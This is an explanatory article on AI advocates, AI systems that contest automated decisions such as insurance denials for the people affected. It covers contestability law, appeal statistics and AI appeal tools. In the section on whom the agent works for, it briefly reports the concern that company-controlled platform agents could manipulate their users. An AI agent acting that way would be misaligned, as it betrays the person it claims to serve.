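# AI advocates for people who contest decisions made by AI

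## What is an AI advocate, and what would it contest?

An AI advocate is an AI system that contests a decision on a person's behalf, often one that another AI has made. Insurers, benefits offices, banks and employers increasingly use software to decide about claims, payments, loans and jobs. The people affected often cannot see how the software reached its result, and many lack the time, money or expertise to dispute it. An AI advocate would do some or all of the work of reading the refusal, collecting the records, looking for mistakes and putting the case to someone who can change the outcome.

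### Automated decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person that an AI or other software makes or largely determines. Legal definitions tend to be narrower. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, counts processing as automated only if no human intervenes and the result has legal or other significant effects on the person. But automated systems may replace a human decision-maker or support one, as Douglas (2025) points out in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*. A clerk who signs whatever the software recommends has formally made the decision, but the person affected is no better able to understand it.

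An AI advocate would usually contest decisions about insurance, benefits, credit and employment. In health insurance, software helps judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Emma Ziegler's note *AI-Generated Denials*, in the Columbia Law Review (2026), covers these judgments in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. Public agencies use automated systems to help decide who qualifies for support. In credit, a model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank rejects anyone whose estimate falls below its chosen threshold. Employers use similar tools to screen applicants and, in some cases, to decide whom to dismiss.

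In *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations for US government systems, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) list several sources of error. The training data may be inaccurate or biased. The software may misstate the law or policy it applies. The data about an individual may be wrong, incomplete or irrelevant, or a human may misread the machine's recommendation. A system that works with probabilities will also produce some wrong decisions even when everyone does their job correctly. These differences matter for appeals because individuals are best placed to catch mistakes in their own files, while bias in the training data is much harder to see from a single case.

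### How a person contests a decision

In a hypothetical case, Marta's doctor requests an MRI scan, and her health insurer's AI refuses to cover it because the insurer requires physiotherapy first and her file shows none. Marta did have physiotherapy, but at another clinic, and the insurer never received the record.

Marta could repeat physiotherapy and reapply, or she could show that she has already had it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the first response, recourse, from the second, contestability. Recourse means accepting the decision as correct and finding what the person can change to get a different one. Contestability means presuming that the decision may be wrong and looking for evidence that would overturn it. Computer scientists have worked far more on recourse, which would be little help to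 Marta because she has already had physiotherapy.

Contestation, like an ordinary appeal, means challenging a decision before someone who has the power to change it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that most respondents expected the same procedures that people already use against human decisions.

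To contest a decision, a person must first learn that it was made and that it can be challenged. Landau and colleagues want the notice of a decision to disclose that an automated process played a part. Merely mentioning a right to appeal does little to help. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about the removal of their content, and 245 had chosen not to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that some of them did not know how and others expected no reply.

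Next the person needs the reasons and the records. The same paper by Lyons and colleagues describes how a Houston school district rated teachers with a statistical system called EVAAS and ended some of their contracts as a result. The company that designed EVAAS treated its source code and method as trade secrets and would not release them. Twelve teachers and their union sued, and successfully argued that they had no meaningful way to challenge the terminations without this information.

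Finding the error is harder than reading an explanation. Suppose an explanation tool shows that, for applicants like you, asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely. That looks absurd, and it may well expose a fault in the model. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with common sense establishes only that the model errs somewhere in the neighbourhood of your case. The decision on your own application may still be right. They identify three kinds of evidence that do justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards:

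- Incorrect data. If the true facts would have led the same model to a different answer, the decision should change.
- Overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model never considered. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce drafts and a version history.
- Predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement among models that are equally well supported. If 30 of 100 such models would approve a loan and 70 would refuse it, then at least 30 of them are wrong about this applicant, whichever answer is correct. Unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it happened to pick, it has to accept a chance of error of roughly 30 percent or more.

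Marta's case falls under incorrect data. The insurer's model, *d*, gives a refusal, *d(x̃)*, on the facts in the insurer's file, *x̃*. If it would give an approval, *d(x)*, on the true facts, *x*, the refusal cannot stand, and the insurer can dispute this only by doubting its own model. To show that the model would approve, Marta needs a way to run it on corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access and recommend that decision-makers provide it.

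Someone then has to argue against the decision. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan because its rules treat any career break as a gap in continuous employment. An applicant can object to the result by showing that the employer encouraged the break for training. An applicant who took parental leave, and who can see the rules, can attack the reasoning as biased against parents. A regulator might challenge the rule for everybody. Each of these challenges needs more information than the one before, and all of them take effort. Landau and colleagues note that low-income people find it especially difficult to contest cuts or denials of benefits, because appeals require paperwork and time away from work or caring duties, and free legal services are severely short of capacity.

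Finally, somebody with the power to change the decision has to reconsider it, because otherwise even an objection backed by good evidence can't change the outcome. In Australian administrative law, which Lyons and colleagues propose as a model, the agency that made the decision usually reviews it first. An outside tribunal may then look at the facts and the law afresh and substitute its own decision. A court can examine only whether the process was lawful, and it sends the matter back if it was not.

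### The right to contest

Most people who dispute an automated decision will deal directly with the institution and never go to court, so the institution's duties to them matter. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. There are exceptions for decisions that are based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract, or authorised by EU or national law. When the decision is based on consent or a contract, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

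This is a real but limited entitlement. A company that ignores Article 22 runs a financial risk, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects an €825 million fine against Uber with the article. But the word "solely" leaves out many decisions in which a human has a nominal part. Article 22(3) also does not cover decisions that a statute authorises, as many benefits decisions may be, and in those cases the person depends on whatever safeguards the statute contains. Regulatory guidance suggests that the organisation reviews its own decision, without specifying how. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, does cover decisions that humans take with the help of high-risk systems. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, a 2025 article in *Frontiers in Communication*, treats Article 86 as an extension of the right to contest, but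 it provides only a right to an explanation and does not require anyone to reconsider the decision.

The value of a right to contest AI decisions depends heavily on its design. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that US proposals for regulating AI have concentrated on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. They argue for adding an individual right modeled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Such a right can vary along two axes, from rules to standards and from procedure to substance. A rule fixes details in advance, such as the form of notice and the deadlines for complaining and replying, while a standard states only that people may contest and leaves the details to others. A purely procedural right guarantees a process, and a substantive one also specifies the grounds on which a person should win.

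On this map, Article 22(3) is close to the corner for bare standards and pure procedure. Marta could demand that a human look at her case, but the paragraph sets no deadline for a reply and lists no grounds for reversing the decision. Kaminski and Urban compare it with, among others, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, under which cardholders dispute credit card charges. An advocate, human or artificial, can do more with a rule than with a standard, because a missed deadline is easy to prove.

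Access to reasons is also limited. In its *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that explanations must be understandable, but excluded the disclosure of in-depth technical information. A commentary on the case, *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the outcome a "pyrrhic victory" for contestation. People can more easily get records about themselves. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work.

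The law may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to EDRi (2026), a European digital rights network, the proposal would turn Article 22 of the GDPR from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and would let organisations refuse, delay or charge for access requests on several new grounds. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 while the European Parliament was still working on its own, so the existing GDPR text still applied.

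### The AI advocate

Until recently, nearly everyone who thought about these procedures assumed that a human would do the contesting. Leofante and colleagues surveyed peer-reviewed AI papers on contestability from 2014 onwards and reported that every approach they identified had human contesters. In some papers the contester was the affected person, in some a representative or a group bringing a joint claim, and in others experts and regulators. The possibility of a machine contester was "not typically considered". The Australian submissions were similar, with only a couple raising the idea of contesting a decision within the AI system or through another one.

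In Leofante and colleagues' scheme, a human or another automated system can contest an AI system's outputs. The contester needs a way to generate grounds for the challenge, the system being challenged needs ways to explain its outputs and redress errors, and both sides need a way to interact. An AI advocate is an automated contester that acts for one affected person. It generates grounds and chooses which to raise based on that person's interest.

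AI advocates can differ in how much they do for the person. The simplest is a chatbot that drafts an appeal letter from what the person types in, leaving them to find the records, check the draft and send it. A more capable assistant reads the refusal and the policy, tells the person which documents are missing and tracks deadlines. An agent with permission to use the person's accounts can request the records itself and file the appeal after the person approves it. The most autonomous agent gathers evidence, files the appeal, answers the institution's objections and escalates the case alone, then tells the person the result. Greater autonomy saves the person work but gives them fewer chances to notice a mistake.

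An AI advocate differs from an explanation and from a human lawyer, though all three are supposed to help the same person. An explanation is information about a decision, normally from the institution that made it. It can be useful in an appeal, but it doesn't make the person's case. A human lawyer argues for the client, can appear in court, and can lose their licence for breaching professional duties. An AI advocate has no licence, but its attraction is that it might be available to people who could never pay a lawyer to dispute the cost of a scan.

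An AI advocate is harder to distinguish from a platform agent, an AI agent that serves a user but is controlled by a company with its own interests, because the two may look identical on the screen. If Marta's insurer offered her an assistant for appeals, it might help her fill in the form correctly but never mention an outside review. Such worries motivate proposals that people should have agents under their own control. When an advocate faces the institution's own AI, the dispute starts to resemble debate, an AI safety method in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do.

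For Marta, an advocate towards the capable end of the scale would do the following:

1. Learning of the decision. It reads the insurer's letter, tells her in plain words that the insurer has refused the scan and why, and notes the last date for an appeal. If the letter does not mention whether software made the decision, it asks.
2. Getting the reasons and records. It requests the insurer's file on her, the coverage rule that the AI applied and, with her permission, the treatment records from the other clinic.
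3. Finding the error. It compares the two sets of records and finds the physiotherapy missing from the insurer's file. It also checks that her treatment meets the coverage rule, because a course that was too short would make this a different and weaker appeal.
4. Arguing it. It writes a short appeal that attaches the clinic's record, cites the rule and asks the insurer to run its assessment again on the corrected file.
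5. Having someone with power reconsider. It asks for a human reviewer who can approve the scan, confirms that this reviewer has the new record, and, if the insurer refuses again, takes the case to whatever outside review is open to her.

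## Why do some people want AI advocates?

Supporters of AI advocates start from the difference between having a right to contest a decision and being able to use it. Few of them set out the whole argument in one place, but it has four steps:

1. Rights to contest go unused because an appeal costs time, knowledge and nerve.
2. Explanations help less as the reasoning of the deciding AI outgrows what a layperson can follow.
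3. Capable AI supplies expertise cheaply.
4. An AI of one's own would therefore restore a right that exists only on paper.

### Appeals that people never file

The best-known figures on how rarely people use their right to appeal come from US health insurance. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals in 2024. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or roughly 3 in every 1,000, and at least 5,881 appeals went to an independent outside reviewer.

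The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, analyses survey answers from 4,589 privately insured adults. One in five said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member, and about half of those people had appealed.

The two figures differ partly because KFF counts claims and the Commonwealth Fund's survey counts people. If Marta's insurer denies thirty claims in a year and she appeals one, she adds thirty denials and one appeal to KFF's data, while the survey counts her as one person who appealed. The survey also includes refusals before treatment, which KFF's data leave out. But these two differences can't explain the whole gap. Among people whose insurer refused to pay after treatment, 47 percent appealed, according to Word & Brown's *21% Of Adults Experienced A Coverage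 Denial In The Past Year* (2026). If each of them appealed one claim, the average person with a denial would need about 150 denied claims a year for the share of denied claims appealed to be as low as KFF's.

The rest of the gap probably comes from what counts as a denial and as an appeal. KFF's denials include duplicate claims, late claims and claims with missing information, and only 5 percent of the reasons that insurers gave concerned medical necessity. When a clinic fixes a mistake by filing a new claim, the old one still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one, and many patients would never notice. The survey asked about refusals that people remembered, and some respondents may have counted a phone call as an appeal. In an earlier KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had any problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal, a rate between the other two. The populations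 also differ, since most people with private insurance get it from an employer, not the marketplace.

The figure of under 1 percent therefore exaggerates how many worthwhile appeals go unfiled. The survey better shows what people do when a refusal hurts them, and even there about half did not appeal. Their reasons fit the first step of the argument. AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026) reports that among people who did not appeal a refusal before treatment, 43 percent doubted an appeal would make a difference, 34 percent were unsure of their right to one and 32 percent did not know whom to contact. An earlier survey by the same foundation asked why people had not challenged unexpected medical bills. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) lists uncertainty about the right to do so (54 percent), the small size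 of the bill (29 percent) and lack of time (25 percent).

The stress of a denial is harder to measure, but it came up throughout the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups. Oscar, a man in his thirties, feared for his credit rating, so he paid for lab tests that his insurer had refused to cover. Some patients said their doctors' offices had threatened to send the bill to debt collectors while the insurer was still considering the appeal.

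Social media users in Europe have faced similar obstacles. After Facebook removed the pages of SIN, a harm-reduction group, the group's staff clicked the button to contest the decision but never reached a human, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Fighting in the Dark*. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, found that people who acted alone in such disputes had almost no options.

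The problem could get worse if institutions learn who gives up. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, law professor Jennifer Oliva warns that insurers could use past claims data to identify expensive patients who are unlikely to appeal. She presents this as a worst case, not something insurers are known to do.

One objection is that unfiled appeals do not show a need for AI advocates. Some people don't appeal because the refusal was correct, or because they decide that a $20 bill is not worth an afternoon. Where people do give up on good cases, the institution could make fewer mistakes or write clearer letters. Several of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed warned against relying on contestation alone, because it burdens the people whom the decision harmed. Human help also works. In the first year of federal grants for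 consumer assistance programmes, states recovered more than $18 million for patients, according to the Commonwealth Fund. But the federal money has since ended, and 19 states have no such programme. Supporters of AI advocates can agree with all these reforms and still ask what Marta should do until they happen.

### Reasons that a layperson cannot follow

Someone refused by a simple credit model can read the list of factors that counted against them. With the most advanced AI, the reasons for a decision may not exist in any form a person can read. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the reasons, if they exist at all, are in patterns of activity inside the network that humans cannot yet interpret. He sees this as a new form of an old problem. Governments need experts to deal with complex matters, and outsiders find it hard to check decisions that rest on expertise.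 People appealing benefits decisions are in a weaker position than a US Supreme Court justice, and even Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, while the Court was considering a technical case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

To address the opacity of AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them, so that those people know to ask for the explanation the Act promises (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). But an explanation only helps someone who can judge it. Even a harmed person's lawyer may be unable to audit the system or make sense of the raw data from an audit, according to *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025).

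The strongest reply is that people rarely need to follow the AI's reasoning in order to beat it. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, separate an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which shows that the decision was acceptable. "We took your age into account" may explain a refused loan perfectly well and still fail to justify it under discrimination law. They model an appeal as a dialogue in which the algorithm, and the organisation around it, stay a black box:

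1. The institution's representative states the decision: the applicant cannot have a youth loan.
2. The applicant denies this, which works like asking "why?" and forces the representative to give a reason.
3. The representative answers that the applicant is over 18.
4. The applicant cites an exception for unemployed people under 25.
5. The representative may dispute the facts, for example by pointing to an identity card that gives the applicant's age as 26.

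The two continue until one runs out of strong enough arguments and loses, and nobody in the exchange looks inside the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. A bank that lends above a threshold probability of repayment can make two kinds of error. It can depart from the decision that the threshold and the applicant's true probability warrant, for example because its model is inaccurate or its data are false. It can also apply both correctly and still refuse someone with a low probability of repaying who would in fact have repaid. They treat proof of the second kind of error as the stronger ground for reversal, and such proof usually comes from the person's own life, like the drafts of the student accused of cheating. Disability Rights Florida's *Self-Advocacy in AI-Driven Decisions* similarly advises that people need not prove that an AI caused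 a denial and need only press for the specific reason, criteria and missing records.

If the insurer gives an AI advocate only the refusal letter, the advocate can't inspect the insurer's model any better than Marta can. But it could supply the knowledge she lacks of rules, exceptions and records, such as the exception in step 4. The second step therefore supports the argument less than it first appears to, and the argument depends more on the third.

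### Cheap expertise

Lawyers, consultants, brokers and personal assistants now help mainly the wealthy. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect AI agents to bring similar help to ordinary users, including help with challenging unfair charges. They say that in late 2025 agents became able to do many online tasks that they had previously failed at. They think agents are now limited mainly by whether websites and companies let them in. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that an agent could give house buyers cheap expert help with negotiation.

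Routine appeals seem well suited to AI help because they involve long documents, published rules and fixed deadlines. Thomson Reuters' *Guiding self-represented litigants* says AI can explain legal concepts in plain language, structure a story and quickly produce a first draft. Clients pay lawyers partly to know what is missing, and the same article warns that AI can leave out key steps or stress the wrong issues, which people without legal experience may not notice.

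Researchers disagree about whether cheap AI is already bringing more people into court. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of US federal filings by people without lawyers rose from 11 to 17 percent, and the researchers who measured this attribute it to AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the share also rose from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012, before such tools existed, and that economic hardship could explain both increases. The number of filings also does not measure whether AI helped people argue well.

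AI also lowers costs for the other side. *Equal Justice and Generative AI* (Markovic, 2025) argues that without reform, AI will entrench the inequalities of an adversarial justice system. Caputo accepts that well-funded parties will buy better systems and use them more skilfully, but argues that because they already dominate these processes, ordinary people may gain more from the same improvement. This is plausible where people currently have no help, because a competent draft would be a large improvement. The argument is weaker if the institution uses its own AI to answer that draft.

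An AI advocate is also of little use if the institution won't deal with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that customers are beginning to use AI agents to make claims, exercise data rights, complain and wait on hold. It advises organisations to admit only registered agents. According to Pattison and colleagues, some websites treat agents as malicious bots and block them, even when a user has authorised the agent.

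### Whom the agent works for

Marta also needs to know that whoever provides the expertise is on her side. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, compare kinds of intermediary. A representative, such as a lawyer, acts for one party, while a go-between, such as a matchmaker, acts between two. Intermediaries also differ in whose interests they advance and how far they determine what the parties can do. The paper describes digital platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and largely determine what their users can do. For instance, eBay stops buyers and sellers from exchanging contact details.

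Platform agents would be in this same position. An agent advocate represents the user alone and could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues treat these as two ends of a continuum. They expect the market to move towards platform agents, because large companies already have the users, the data and the need to earn back their investments in AI. They worry that a platform agent could gather as much information about its user as a close friend has and use it to manipulate them. An appeals assistant from Marta's insurer would be close to the platform end.

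Their case for advocates is ultimately about power. If two parties can deal with each other only through a self-interested go-between, both are exposed to its arbitrary decisions. Having their own representatives would free them from this. Pattison and colleagues come closest to the fourth step of the argument when they write that agents could give people leverage where choice is "formally available but practically weak". They also hope that agents will help users identify shared grievances and coordinate complaints. Coordination could matter a good deal, because public-interest groups win visibility and access that individuals could not gain alone, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026).

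Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge problems with AI advocates. Ensuring that an agent is loyal to its user is "far from solved", and a company that starts by building advocates may later find platform agents more profitable. They still argue that society should move as far towards advocates as it safely can, with the help of public computing power, open models and competition law. Users might also be unable to tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one.

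Both proposals concern online markets, where much of an agent's power comes from the threat to take the user's business elsewhere. They are harder to apply to automated decisions. Marta can't change insurers halfway through a dispute about a scan, and someone who claims disability benefits has no other agency to turn to. Their advocates would have to persuade a judge, meaning whoever hears the arguments and decides the dispute. If the insurer's reviewer approves every refusal without reading the file, a better appeal won't change the outcome.

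Few authors apply the idea directly to automated decisions. Caputo comes closest. He proposes that the AI interface an agency uses to explain a refusal should also tell claimants what evidence would help, which deadlines apply and how to appeal, and he calls this a "partial remedy" for people who cannot afford a lawyer. But the agency would provide the interface, which would give information without advising anyone whether to appeal, so it is not an advocate by the standard of Kapoor and colleagues. Caputo also warns that agencies could slant such tools. Leofante and colleagues allow for a machine that contests another machine, but they focus on the form of the exchange, not on whose side the contester is on. In the dialogue that Dignum and colleagues describe, the affected person does the arguing. The complete case for a personal AI that fights automated decisions has to be assembled from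 these sources.

### Equality of arms

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when someone's civil rights are at stake or they face a criminal charge. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) explains that this guarantee implies equality of arms, although the term does not appear in the text. Under this principle, neither party may face a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case.

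Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights show how this works. In *Dombo Beheer v. the Netherlands* (1993), a company and a bank disagreed about an oral agreement between their representatives. The Dutch courts let only the bank's representative testify, and the Court found a violation. In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), McDonald's had sued two campaigners of modest means for libel. They had to defend themselves in a 313-day trial without legal aid, though volunteer lawyers gave them some help. The Court again found a violation, but it did not require the state to make the two sides fully equal.

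The second case shows why the principle appeals to people who want AI advocates. If an institution can use AI to assess a case, draft the refusal and answer objections, a person with only a form letter may be at a substantial disadvantage, even though the formal rules treat both sides alike. Peluso Lopes, who writes about judges who use AI, also describes research on why people accept decisions. In laboratory studies by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, participants thought outcomes were fairer when the disputants had more control over the evidence and arguments. An advocate could give Marta more of that control, or less if it wrote everything without asking her. A procedure that feels fairer does not necessarily produce more accurate decisions.

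The principle has limited legal reach here because Article 6 applies only to hearings before tribunals in states that have signed the Convention. It would not govern a US insurer's review of its own refusal. Where it does apply, the state must give each side a reasonable opportunity to put its case. If there were enough lawyers or trained caseworkers, they could provide that as well as an AI could.

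## Do people who appeal with AI win more often?

There is no good evidence yet on whether an AI can help a claimant as well as a lawyer or caseworker could. US health insurance is the best place to look, because insurers, doctors and patients there already use AI against one another. Companies that make AI appeal tools report success rates from just over half to almost nine in ten. But ordinary appeals succeed from about a third to four fifths of the time, depending on the type of insurance, and no published trial appears to have compared appeals made with and without AI in similar cases.

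### What insurers and doctors automate

Health insurers use AI mainly in utilisation review, which means deciding whether to pay for care that a doctor recommends. They may decide before treatment (prior authorisation), during it, or afterwards, when the claim arrives. In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of US insurance regulators, surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states and found that 84 percent used AI for some purpose, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026).

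That figure includes uses unrelated to refusing treatment, such as marketing and fraud detection. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), a summary of their January 2026 article in *Health Affairs*, reports from the same survey that 44 percent used AI to decide claims and 37 percent used it for prior authorisation. The software often checks whether a patient meets the insurer's requirements and drafts a recommendation and letter. The law requires many plans to have a medical professional review every denial. Mello and colleagues worry that a reviewer who starts from an AI's summary of the file will already have an answer in mind. They want insurers to use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and to have a professional assess the harder ones without an AI summary.

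The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth used for decisions about rehabilitation and nursing care after a hospital stay. The company refused 8.7 percent of requests for such care in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022, according to a Senate subcommittee investigation reported by Healthcare Dive. UnitedHealth introduced the tool over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the rise. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) describes an allegation by patients suing UnitedHealth that the company reversed more than 90 percent of the denials that people appealed. Even if this is true, it doesn't mean that 90 percent of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The same caution applies to the success rates of AI tools.

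Doctors also use AI, and *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* (Collins, 2026) describes one such product, Blue, developed by the surgeon Bradford Bichey. When someone says "United" during a consultation, Blue prepares a document that matches UnitedHealthcare's published requirements and explains why none of the insurer's exclusions apply. Bichey says most of his appeals just point the insurer to a paragraph it overlooked. Another surgeon, Yolanda Troublefield, suspects that an insurer's AI refused a child's ear operation because it read the part of her note that mentioned an acute infection but missed the diagnosis of recurrent infections.

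Mello and colleagues compare the situation to an arms race. They think AI could approve clear cases faster, help doctors submit complete requests and make appeals easier to write, but insurers have incentives both to speed up care and to deny it more cheaply. They also warn that software that predicts which appeals will succeed learns from the insurer's past decisions. If an insurer has wrongly refused a treatment for years, the software may treat those refusals as correct and steer people away from good appeals. Savings on one side can also create work for the other. According to Collins, a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute found that AI may cut an individual organisation's costs for prior authorisation but has not lowered costs across the system.

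### How a patient tool builds an appeal

Patients have several tools of their own. Counterforce Health, a non-profit, and Fight Health Insurance offer theirs free. Claimable, a company, charges about $50 per appeal. The process is similar in each, and the details below come from Counterforce and Claimable:

1. Collecting the case. The patient uploads the refusal letter, the insurance policy and any supporting documents, such as a doctor's letter, as GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) describes. Claimable also asks about the patient's health and history.
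2. Finding grounds. Claimable's software compares the case with a library of medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals. Counterforce's founders trained their system on billing codes, the decisions of outside reviewers and lawsuits against insurers, according to CityView, a North Carolina news outlet.
3. Drafting. A language model writes a letter that answers the insurer's stated reason for refusing.
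4. Checking. At Claimable, other AI models look for errors before the patient reviews the letter, as its co-founder Zach Veigulis, in *Revealed*, explains. Counterforce makes its AI cite sources for its facts. Neal Shah, who co-founded Counterforce, told CityView that the AI never makes things up, a claim that should be treated with caution until somebody tests it independently.
5. Sending. Counterforce's users download the letter and send it themselves. Claimable sends it by fax and post, and asks for a decision within 72 hours when the case is urgent.
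6. Following up. Counterforce has been testing a voice agent called Maxwell that phones the insurer to chase the appeal.

An AI can also reuse arguments that have worked before. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) repeats an example from *TIME* similar to Marta's case. If an insurer requires an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI, and a California regulator has overturned that requirement for someone else, the AI can quote the regulator's wording in the new letter.

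Marta would probably still have to request the other clinic's record herself, because these tools start from the documents that the patient supplies.

### The success rates

Ordinary success rates vary by type of insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers only requests made before treatment, which KFF's 2024 marketplace figures leave out, and counts partial reversals as successes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures for the largest insurers, but the rules let insurers publish percentages without the number of appeals they are based on. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* covers outside reviewers in New York, who see cases after the insurer has refused again.

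The figures for the AI tools come from their makers. Claimable's launch announcement (Claimable, 2024) gives a result for its pilot, and IBTimes UK's *Claimable* has a later claim by Claimable's chief executive. Scheetz and Bean (2026), in *Becker's Hospital Review*, repeat figures that Bloomberg reported in April 2026. For Counterforce, GrepBeat gives one rate, and *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health* gives a higher one. CareYaya, a company that Shah also runs, published the higher figure.

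| Appeals | Number | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims, 2024 | At least 262,982 | 34 to 37% | KFF |
| Marketplace prior authorisation, 2025 | Not published | 43% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | About 470,000 | 80.7% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2025 | Not published | 67% | KFF |
| Outside review in New York, 2019 to 2025 | 51,394 | 46.7% | ACDIS |
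| Claimable, pilot | Not given | 80% | Claimable |
| Claimable, early customers | "Hundreds" | Over 85% | IBTimes UK |
| Claimable, by April 2026 | About 4,000 patients | About 75% | Scheetz and Bean |
| Counterforce, May 2025 | Not given | Over 50% | GrepBeat |
| Counterforce, later claim | "Thousands" | 70% | CareYaya |

The first row is a range because KFF says insurers upheld 66 percent of denials on appeal, while its raw counts (165,863 upheld out of 262,982) give 63 percent. The 470,000 appeals in the third row are 11.5 percent of 4.1 million denials. The two Medicare Advantage rates cover different years and different sets of insurers, so the drop from 80.7 to 67 percent may not reflect a real change.

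Claimable's 75 percent success rate is about twice the rate for marketplace claims, but below the 2024 rate for Medicare Advantage. The right comparison depends on which plans Claimable's customers have, and the company accepts people from every kind of plan. If half of them had Medicare Advantage and half had marketplace plans, and each group won at its ordinary 2024 rate, about 58 percent would win without AI. The pilot's announcement compares its 80 percent with an "average" that works out to 50 percent, but doesn't specify whose average that is.

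Even within Medicare Advantage, the success rate of appeals in 2024 ranged from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene. A Centene member who sent a poor letter would still have had a very good chance of winning.

### Who appeals, and with which cases

People who use an appeal tool have already decided to fight, and they probably have better cases than the average person with a denial. They are likely to have a doctor who supports the treatment and records that back it up. Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026) opens with Bryan Kopsick, a 30-year-old golf caddy who had controlled his Crohn's disease with the same drug since he was 12. His new insurer wanted him to try cheaper drugs first. His 18 years of successful treatment are strong evidence whether or not AI writes the appeal.

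Companies also choose which cases their tools handle, and a company could raise its success rate just by avoiding cases that are hard to win. To limit invented facts, Claimable confines its software to material it has selected, so it can automate appeals for only 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. It began with drugs that insurers often refuse to people with migraine and autoimmune diseases. Other kinds of appeal often fail. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* found that appeals to Medicare's independent reviewers over GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, had low success rates from 2020 to 2025. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?*, a study of one nursing facility, found that only 11 of the 47 patients who appealed against their discharge won.

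Claimable's success rate seems to have fallen as it grew, from over 85 percent when it had filed hundreds of appeals to about 75 percent across 4,000 patients. Perhaps it started with the easiest cases, or the early numbers were noisy. Even if the tool's effect stayed the same, it could have had either success rate depending on which patients it served.

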